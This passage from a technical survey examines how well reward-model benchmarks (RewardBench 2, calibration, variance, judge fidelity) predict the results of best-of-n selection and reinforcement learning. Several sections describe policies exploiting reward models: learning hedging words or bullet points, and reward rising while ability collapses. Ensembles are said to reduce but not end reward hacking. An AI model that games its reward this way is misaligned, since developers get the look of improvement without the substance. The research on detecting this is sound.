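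They then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the highest gold score differed from policy to policy, and the most accurate one was not always the best, whether they measured accuracy on-policy or off-policy.

Choosing a reward model by variance alone would have meant choosing the wrong one. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest variance for every policy. Training against it also produced the largest increase in its own score, as the theory would suggest, but the gold score didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

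### A judge with almost constant scores

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training with a judge that had better results on fixed responses produced a worse policy. Each question had a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for that question. The judge checked whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

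The study compared two kinds of judge. A "generative" judge writes a yes-or-no verdict. A "probe" is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion. GPT-4o labels served as the ground truth for training the probes and for testing both kinds of judge.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for a GRPO run with the same 4-billion-parameter policy, 1,600 science questions and four responses per question. GPT-4o scored the final policies on 100 other questions. Agreement on fixed responses is measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria that responses meet and those they don't. The spread is the average standard deviation of the rewards within a group of four responses:

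| Judge | Agreement on fixed responses | Spread within groups | Final policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

Of the three probes used to train policies with GRPO, the 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses but trained the weakest policy. All three improved on the starting score of 0.232, with the 0.6B probe reaching 0.562 and the 4B probe 0.588. In every group examined, the 8B probe gave all four responses a reward above 0.95. Xie and colleagues suggest that such similar rewards gave GRPO little information for ranking the responses.

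GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so a spread of 0.0005 produces advantages as large as a spread of 0.032 does. The small spread therefore can't be the whole explanation. More likely, differences of 0.0005 were mostly unrelated to quality, and GRPO amplified them. One response from the policy trained with the 8B probe contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it a score of zero.

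Saturation may also have been a result of the training rather than a cause of how it turned out. The spreads were measured at the end of training, when each judge was scoring responses from the policy it had trained. A policy that had learned to satisfy the 8B probe would get rewards near 1 on everything, even if the probe had separated the responses well at the start. Measuring the spread throughout training would help distinguish the two explanations.

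The spreads also come from only eight groups per judge, and the 95% intervals for the policies trained with the two probes just overlap (0.573–0.708 for the 1.7B probe and 0.432–0.575 for the 8B probe). The fixed-response score for the 1.7B probe comes from a version fitted on more data than the one used in training. Still, the study doesn't support choosing the judge with the widest spread, since the generative judge had three times the spread of the 1.7B probe but the policy trained with it scored lower.

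### Margins between equally good responses

Some prompts have many good answers, and a large margin between two of them teaches the policy an unintended preference. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests for this. It checks first that correct answers outscore incorrect ones, and second that the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues explain that a reward model that passes the second check pushes a policy more strongly towards correct answers than towards any particular correct answer.

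The Ties score is 0.6 times the share of prompts that pass the first check plus 0.4 times the share that pass the second. Since Ties is one of six equally weighted domains, the second check accounts for only about 7% of the overall RewardBench 2 score.

Scores on Ties do not always follow the overall ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the benchmark, scored 81.2% on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored 90.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 67.4%, although it was above 90% on Safety and Focus. Across 113 reward models, Ties scores predicted best-of-16 results less well than scores on most other domains did. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the tasks they used to measure those results directly tested the ability that Ties measures.

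Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call unwanted margins between equally good responses "oversensitivity". One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. The table shows the scores that the reward model Skywork V1 gave to seven answers, and the advantages GRPO would compute if a policy sampled these seven as a group:

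| Answer | Correct? | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 1.39 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 1.34 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.52 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | −0.38 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | −0.81 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | −0.87 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | −1.20 |

Training on this group with Skywork V1's rewards would make two correct answers less likely. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones would instead give every correct answer an advantage of 0.63 and every wrong one an advantage of −1.58. Skywork V1 scores the correct answer higher in nine of the ten correct-incorrect pairs, so its pairwise accuracy of 90% would give little sign of the problem.

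The scores have plenty of variance, but about 60% of it comes from differences between equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues respond to the argument for high variance by saying that variance helps when it separates responses of different quality but is harmful among equally good ones. The two views are compatible because the theorem about slow training shows only that very low variance is a problem. But a developer who picks the reward model with the highest variance may be picking the one with the strongest arbitrary preferences.

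*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, proposes checking a reward model's advantages as well as its scores. One of its metrics counts advantages with the wrong sign. In the Wimbledon group, two of the five correct answers have a negative advantage, and neither wrong answer has a positive one. Another metric measures errors in the size of the advantages:

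1 − (average squared error of the advantages) / (variance of the gold advantages), with a minimum of zero.

This second metric is a rescaled version of within-prompt correlation, so it adds less than it appears to. When two sets of scores both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared difference between them is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is their Pearson correlation. The metric therefore equals 2ρ − 1, with ρ averaged over prompts, as long as no group is completely tied. For the Wimbledon group, the metric is 0.27.

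### Does removing small differences help?

Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. They treat any difference in score up to a tolerance ε as a tie.

- Discriminative ability is the share of pairs of unequal quality in which the better response scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the share of pairs of equal quality in which the scores differ by no more than ε.

A reward model can have high discriminative ability but low specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, and a reward model's score is the quality level plus an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The errors are too small to reverse the order of two levels, so pairwise accuracy on responses of different quality is 100%. With a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability for neighbouring levels is 99.5%, but specificity is only 19%. Rounding each score to the nearest level would raise both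 measures to 100%.

Real reward models don't come with marked levels, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them. They run the reward model on each response four times with 2% of its units randomly switched off, and use the variation in its scores to measure uncertainty. They then group responses whose scores are probably close and replace each score with its group's rank. This procedure made GRPO training about 15% slower.

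They tested the method on the Ties prompts, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. The table gives percentages before and after grouping:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | RewardBench 2's Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
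| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Specificity rose for all four reward models, but the benchmark's own score fell for each of them. Grouping sometimes ties a correct answer with an incorrect one, and one such tie fails the benchmark's first check. These scores don't show whether grouping is an improvement, because that depends on how much a wrong tie matters compared with an unwanted preference.

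Training results are a better test. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on preference data in which most pairs rewarded following instructions, and 10% or 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the original scores from the 20% version hedged more and more and became worse at following instructions. Asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, it eventually replied, "You could be a Casino possibly". A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions.

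They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on ordinary prompts, using the four reward models in the table and two strengths of KL penalty. Testing on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between original and grouped scores. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in ten of them and never significantly worse. On the MATH benchmark with the weaker penalty, for example, it raised the result with GRM from 39.5% to 45.9%. The policy had scored 47.2% before training, so grouping made the drop smaller but did not prevent it.

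The evidence is encouraging but limited. Each condition had only three training runs, so one standard deviation is a weak threshold for significance, and the three benchmarks tested the same policies. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average MATH accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after grouping, but the drop didn't count as significant because one collapsed run made the results vary so much. All the experiments started from the same language model. They also used GRPO, which amplifies small differences, so the benefit may be smaller with PPO or RLOO.

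### Do small margins on wrong pairs show a better reward model?

A reward model that is narrowly wrong seems safer than one that is confidently wrong. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Beyond Binary Preferences* to support a new way to train reward models. Their data came from people who rated how much better one response was than another on a seven-level scale. Their method learns the reward model together with thresholds that mark how large a difference in score corresponds to "slightly better", "better" and so on.

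They compared it with ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the same data and tested both reward models on RewardBench:

| | Bradley-Terry | With learned thresholds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs | 433 | 282 | 1.5 |
| Mean margin on wrong pairs | 3.83 | 0.50 | 7.6 |
| Largest margin on a wrong pair | about 20 | about 2.5 | 8 |

The drop in errors is a real improvement on this test because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the drop in margins may not be, because margins also depend on the scores' scale. Dividing all of Model 1's scores by ten would reduce its mean margin on wrong pairs from 1.25 to 0.125 without correcting any errors. That 90% reduction is larger than the 87% that Afsharrad and colleagues report.

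Their training method should produce smaller scores because it includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds from growing, and they show that this also keeps the scores within a narrow range. Without the penalty, the scores grow throughout training. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has no thresholds, so this penalty can't limit its scores. The mean and the largest margin on wrong pairs also shrank by about the same factor. This is consistent with the scores simply becoming about eight times smaller, but two numbers can't prove that nothing else changed.

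A fair comparison would divide a model's mean margin on wrong pairs by its mean margin on right pairs, a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For Model 1 this ratio is 1.25/0.83 = 1.5, so the model is more confident when wrong than when right. Afsharrad and colleagues analyse only the wrong pairs, so their results don't provide this ratio.

Another of their experiments does account for differences in scale. They took three other reward models, trained with simpler methods of using the seven levels, and fitted thresholds to each one's scores after training. They then used each model's score differences to predict how strongly people had preferred one response on 448 test pairs. The model with jointly learned thresholds was within one level of the human label on 72.5% of pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best of the others. Its margins therefore carried more information about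 the strength of people's preferences.

These tests used fixed responses, so it remains unknown whether this leads to better policies. With PPO or RLOO, an error with a small margin does little harm if the other margins are larger, but with GRPO the same error can have a large effect when the other responses in the group also have similar scores. To compare errors, a developer should therefore normalise the scores of the policy's responses as the training algorithm does before measuring the margins.

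## Does calibration predict how a reward model behaves under optimization?

Calibration doesn't predict how a reward model behaves under best-of-n selection, because a developer can greatly improve the model's calibration without changing any of its choices. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, but the one direct test also found almost no relationship. Calibration matters more when a system uses the probability itself, for example to decide how many responses to sample.

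### Why rescaling changes ECE but not selection

Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of test pairs correctly and scores its preferred response 2.94 points higher on every pair. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that margin into a confidence of 95%, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.20. Multiplying all the scores by about 0.37 brings the ECE down to zero:

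| | Original scores | Scores × 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Margin | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| Confidence | 95% | 75% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three error measures improve, but best-of-n selection returns the same response as before for every prompt and every n, because multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. ECE can also be lower for the less accurate of two reward models. A model that is right on 60% of pairs with 60% confidence has an ECE of 0, while one that is right on 90% with 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.09.

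Rescaling the scores matters for PPO or RLOO with a KL penalty. Multiplying them by 0.37 has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty 2.7 times stronger. An overconfident reward model may therefore move the policy further from its starting point than the developer expects. The developer can correct this by adjusting the penalty, without measuring calibration.

After rescaling, the model in the example gives every pair the same 75% confidence, so its confidence doesn't indicate which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose a second model is 95% confident on half the pairs and right on 95% of those, and 55% confident on the other half and right on 55%. It also has 75% accuracy and an ECE of zero, but its confidence shows which half is more reliable. Its Brier score is better, at 0.15 compared with 0.19 for the first model.

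### A calibrated model that selects badly

Calibration also failed to track selection performance in a real test. Park and colleagues studied process reward models, which score partial solutions to maths problems. They interpreted each score as the probability that continuing from that point leads to a correct answer. To estimate the true probability, they had the policy finish each partial solution eight times and counted the correct results. One model, ReasonEval, was fairly well calibrated from the start. Another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was badly overconfident.

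The Qwen reward model was overconfident but much better than ReasonEval at best-of-64 selection. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, the small reasoning model R1-Qwen-7B was right 75.6% of the time with a single sample. Selecting with the Qwen reward model raised this to 86.4%, and ReasonEval lowered it to 62.8%. The Qwen reward model improved the results of all six policies tested, and ReasonEval worsened the results of three.

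A process reward model can be well calibrated if its scores track how hard each problem is, even if they don't separate correct solutions from wrong ones. Suppose it gives every solution to an easy problem 90% and every solution to a hard problem 10%, and the policy succeeds at exactly those rates. Its ECE is zero, but using its scores to choose among solutions to the same problem is no better than picking at random. ReasonEval did worse than random for some policies, so it must also have scored wrong solutions above correct ones on some problems.

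### Could the direct test have found an effect?

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, ECE barely correlated with the results of either optimization method. Choosing the reward model by ECE was little better than choosing at random. For best-of-n selection, choosing by ECE gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.36, compared with about 0.31 for a random pick and 0.65 for choosing by pairwise accuracy.

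The scale of the scores can't affect best-of-n selection, so ECE could have predicted those results only if it correlated with ranking quality. That was unlikely in this experiment, because the ten reward models were all trained with the same penalty on large scores and differed only in their share of flipped labels. Flipped labels tend to lower confidence as well as accuracy, because a model trained on contradictory labels learns to predict probabilities closer to 50%. For example, a model that is right on 90% of pairs with 85% confidence and one that is right on 70% with 65% confidence both have an ECE of 0.05, but the first would normally lead to a much better policy.

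The PPO runs were also a poor test of whether the scale of the scores matters, because they had no KL penalty to balance against the scores. Wen and colleagues' result shows that ECE is a bad substitute for accuracy when reward models differ in label noise, but not whether calibration would help to choose between two equally accurate reward models. A better experiment would match reward models on accuracy, fit the scale of each model's scores, and test whether the models whose confidence best predicts their errors lead to better policies.

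### Why calibration often improves along with accuracy

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy. They took the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and converted each model's scores for the four responses to a prompt into probabilities that each response was the best. They computed ECE over all these probabilities, using ten bins and leaving out the Ties domain. The correlation was strongest for the Focus and Safety domains and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in Focus and Safety, whereas one small error can make a maths answer wrong.

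Part of the correlation may come from how ECE works. Suppose every reward model gives its top choice a 90% chance of being best and splits the rest equally. A model that picks correctly on 80% of prompts would have an ECE of 0.05 by this measure, and one that picks correctly on 60% would have 0.15. ECE would rank the models by accuracy even though none of them adjusts its confidence. This could also explain why Wen and colleagues' result differs, since confidence probably fell along with accuracy there.

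Thies and colleagues give an example of a model that is calibrated on pairs but not on the choice among several responses. In it, all six orders of three items are equally likely. The model gives a probability of 1/3 to the order 1-2-3, 1/3 to 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly gives each item a 50% chance of beating each other item, but it gives item 2 only a 17% chance of coming first, when the true chance is 33%. A reward model with one score per response couldn't produce this distribution, but Thies and colleagues prove that pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee calibration on full rankings for such models either. They ran no optimization and left the effect on fine-tuning to future work.

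*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) reports a large improvement in calibration from a new kind of reward model. The model gives a probability to each mark from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a mark drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's, and training raises this chance for the preferred response. A second version also learns from labels that rate each response as good, normal or bad. It concentrates probability on marks 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones.

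The researchers measured ECE on RewardBench by grouping the marks into the same three levels and comparing them with labels checked by GPT-4o and people. These are the results for the models with 32 billion parameters, together with their ordinary benchmark scores:

| | ECE | Accuracy in the ECE test | RewardBench | PPE correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 baseline | 26.7% | 69.6% | – | – | – |
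| Ordinal model | 10.6% | 81.0% | 91.3% | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| With quality labels | 5.2% | 90.9% | 88.9% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Adding quality labels halved the ECE and raised accuracy in the same test by almost ten points. The ordinary RewardBench score fell by 2.4 points, so the accuracy in that test is probably the share of responses put in the right quality level. Of the other two benchmark scores, one rose and one fell by about a point. The model had trained on the three quality levels used in the test, so the better ECE may not carry over to preference probabilities for pairs.

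How the model turned its probabilities into a score mattered more for ranking. Using the most likely mark as the score, instead of the average mark, lowered benchmark results by 8.7 to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. The probabilities, and so their calibration, were the same in both cases.

The paper reports no policy training. Its test closest to best-of-n selection used 500 role-play questions with five to ten fixed responses each. The top-scored response was good on 54.1% of questions without quality labels and 55.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

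### Choosing how many samples to draw

If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To make that chance at least C, a developer needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For C = 99%, this gives 2 samples when p is 90%, 7 when p is 50% and 44 when p is 10%. If a reward model estimates p at 90% when it is actually 10%, the developer would stop after two samples, with only a 19% chance of having a correct one, however well the model ranks solutions.

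Park and colleagues used this formula to choose how many samples to draw for each problem, up to 64. The process reward model scored each problem before the policy had written anything. A Bradley-Terry model couldn't do this reliably, because its training doesn't fix the level of its scores for each problem.

They first calibrated the reward model. They had each policy write eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set, and estimated the chance of success from every intermediate step. They then fine-tuned the reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of that chance. Predicting the average would overestimate the chance for many problems and lead to too few samples, so they used the 10% quantile. The original reward model still picked the final response.

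The table shows results on the 500 MATH test problems, using the Qwen process reward model:

| Policy | One sample | Best-of-64 | Adaptive n, original scores | Adaptive n, calibrated scores | Average n with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 16 |
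| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 22 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

The original scores were so overconfident that the program drew only one sample for almost every problem, so it had nothing to select from. With calibrated scores, the program's accuracy was within 0.7 to 2.2 points of best-of-64, and it drew 23% to 64% as many samples. It drew about four times as many samples for the hardest problems as for the easiest. The table doesn't show whether adapting n beats a fixed n of the same average size, such as 20 samples for every problem with R1-Qwen-7B.

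The method saved little on 60 harder problems from the AIME, a US maths competition, where it used 91 to 100% of the full budget. Calibration still improved on these problems, with ECE falling from 0.51 to 0.07 for R1-Qwen-7B and to 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B. But Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the problems, so a model could reach an ECE that low by predicting failure every time.

Simpler corrections worked less well. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, can fix a reward model that is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, but it did poorly on the AIME problems, where the size of the error varied. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model could take into account the type of problem and the position in the solution.

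They also tested adaptive budgets in beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising ones. With R1-Qwen-7B on the MATH problems, one version reached 87.4% accuracy using 37% of the usual budget, while ordinary beam search reached 82.8% accuracy. Each beam search result comes from a single run, so the difference in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in budget.

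### Abstaining and penalising uncertain rewards

Abstaining also requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to label preference pairs and sends those below 90% confidence to a human. The model that is always 95% confident and right on 75% of pairs would send none, leaving a quarter of the labels wrong. After rescaling, it would send all of them, which is safer but saves no work. The model whose confidence is 95% on half the pairs and 55% on the other half would send only the second half, and 95% of the labels it kept would be right. Park and colleagues suggest using calibrated scores to decide when a system should answer "I don't know" or pass a question to a stronger model, but didn't test either use.

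Penalising uncertain rewards in training requires a different measure of uncertainty from a calibrated preference probability. A reward model may give two responses a 50% chance each of being preferred because they are equally good, or because its training data contained nothing like them. Only the second case is a reason to distrust the scores, but the probability is the same in both.

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty for each response. Some are ensembles, which measure how much the scores from several trained versions of a model disagree. The others use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or a Bayesian output layer. A training program can subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the score. If A scores 3 with an uncertainty of 2, and B scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2, subtracting the full uncertainty leaves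 1 for A and 1.8 for B. Unlike rescaling, this penalty can change which response wins. Because the developer chooses the multiple, the overall size of the uncertainties matters less than whether they are largest where the scores are most wrong, which ordinary ECE doesn't measure.

The members of an ensemble also need a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If two members agreed on the margin of every pair but one scored everything five points higher, the ensemble would appear very uncertain. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training loss that keeps the members' scores centred on zero.

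The study trained reward models on three preference datasets, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. At the two model sizes with detailed calibration results, every method had an ECE below 0.1. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the underlying model fixed did much better when that model had already undergone reward model training. The researchers had excluded settings with a validation ECE above 0.05, which partly explains why the calibration results were similar.

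They also checked whether the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability were consistent with the actual results, and found errors below 0.01. A low error doesn't show the bounds are useful, because bounds of 0% and 100% would always be consistent with the results.

*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to keep the effects of training separate from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. It cites several studies that penalise uncertain rewards, including Coste and colleagues' work on ensembles. It also cites a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. One likely reason is that ensemble members trained on the same data can share an error. If they all overrate long answers, they will agree on those scores, so the penalty will be small where the policy can exploit the error.

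## Why is reinforcement learning harder to predict than best-of-n selection?

Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, so the result also depends on which responses the policy writes at the start, how the algorithm uses the scores, and what the policy learns to write later. An ordinary benchmark score measures none of these. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the results of PPO less well than those of best-of-n selection, and later studies found a much wider gap.

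### RewardBench 2 tested on both uses

Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on RewardBench 2, their benchmark in which most prompts have four responses, predict the results of best-of-16 selection and PPO. For best-of-16, the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one response per prompt. Their benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of the responses they chose. With 113 models, the 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best single predictor, and Math predicted maths and coding results especially well.

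Two choices made a high correlation easier to reach. The reward models varied widely in quality, and among models with a third of that spread, the same relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.5. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a weak policy. Stronger policies got more of the 16 responses right, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. The benchmark may therefore be less informative about best-of-n results with a strong policy.

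For the PPO test, they trained the same starting policy against 17 of their own reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
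| As above, but trained to be poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, but trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores did not predict how good the resulting policies would be. The reward models' scores ranged over almost 19 points, but the policies scored within 1.2 points of one another. The lowest-scoring reward model led to a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. Part of this may come from how Malik and colleagues reported the results. For each reward model, they took the best checkpoint from any point in training, across several settings, so the results would not show whether a reward model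 ruined the policy later in training.

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results of all 17. With PPO, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the well-matched group.

Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on other benchmarks. Leaving out the three deliberately poor ones, their published figures give these Pearson correlations:

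| Benchmark | With best-of-16 results | With PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

The negative figures come mainly from the five mismatched reward models, which scored well on most benchmarks and did badly in PPO. These figures don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The best-of-16 results have a correlation of −0.54 with the PPO results, so even a benchmark that predicted the best-of-16 results perfectly would have led to the wrong choice of reward models for PPO.

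Adding the three poor reward models back raises the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results from −0.72 to 0.72. The higher figure depends heavily on one model, because the policy trained with it fell to 38.0. Without that model, the correlation is 0.21.

### Why a mismatched reward model might fail

The mismatch is between two models that both come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ only in their later training.

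The Llama-based reward models could judge Tulu's responses reasonably well, since the best-of-16 test used responses from the same starting policy. Their failure in PPO must involve something that test left out. PPO used different prompts, the policy's responses changed during training, and PPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

If the Llama-based models gave smaller scores, the same KL penalty would have constrained the policy more. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with the penalty strength lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. But this reduced the penalty by a factor of only about 1.5, and score scales can differ by much more.

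They advise developers using PPO to follow the training recipe of the leaderboard's top model in their own setup, rather than simply download that model. In the experiments, this would mean starting from a model of the same lineage as the policy.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

A judge can choose the right response for a reason that stops working once the policy adapts to it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two language models that explain their reasoning before choosing between two responses. Their accuracy was almost the same on three test sets, but their explanations differed a lot:

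| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

"Wrong reasons" is the share of correct choices for which the judge's explanation missed why the chosen response was better. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points.

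Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with PPO against each judge. The judge compared every new response with a fixed reference response from another model. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred the new response and −1 if it didn't, with a limit on length. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. With RRM-32B, its average score collapsed.

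Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to produce one feature without another that usually accompanies it in test pairs. If sympathetic replies also tend to have bullet points, a judge that scores replies only on bullet points will often pick the right one. During training, the policy can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic, and the reward will still rise. Best-of-n selection can exploit the same weakness, but only among responses the policy already writes.

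To check the reasons, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, using the known label or the comments of human reviewers. It then judged whether each explanation named the same deciding factor. Lai and colleagues call the share of pairs with both the right choice and the right reason the fidelity score. Its Pearson correlation with the policies' average results was far higher than that of accuracy. But the size of the gap depends heavily on RRM-32B, as a recalculation from the published figures shows:

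| Test set | Accuracy, all 7 judges | Fidelity, all 7 judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better with six judges, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the headline correlations. Lai and colleagues trained four of the seven judges themselves, and the two they trained specifically to match reference explanations led to the best policies. That could be because sound reasons make a better reward, or because learning from a stronger model's explanations improves a judge in many ways.

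The training experiments give a more direct comparison. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter judge only for correct choices raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with this judge scored 57.6 on average, slightly below the 58.1 with the original judge. Rewarding the judge for correct choices with matching explanations gave almost the same accuracy, 89.8%, but the resulting policy scored 59.7. These gaps are small, but they are consistent with the idea that accuracy can rise without the reward becoming more useful.

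The check of reasons is also probably biased toward Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. When tested as a judge itself, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, between 1.6% and 5.6%. Human annotators checked 53 examples and mostly agreed with its decisions about matches (F1 of 0.90).

### Benchmarks closer to the final task

A benchmark may predict the results of reinforcement learning better if it covers the same subject as the final test. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. Each prompt has one good response and three worse ones. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural questions in several languages.

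CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the results, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, accounted for less than 10%. CARB also predicted results better in best-of-16 tests with 20 reward models. Both benchmarks were compared against the same policies, so neither the training algorithm nor the spread of the results explains the difference, which probably comes from the subject of the prompts. The high figure for CARB may still be partly due to variety among the reward models, which differed in base model, training data and settings.

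Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. In each pair, both responses are good in general, but only one meets the user's personal criteria. To test the benchmark, they used best-of-16 selection and PPO with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model graded the results against the criteria. They report these Spearman correlations between each benchmark's ranking of the reward models and their ranking by results:

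| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |

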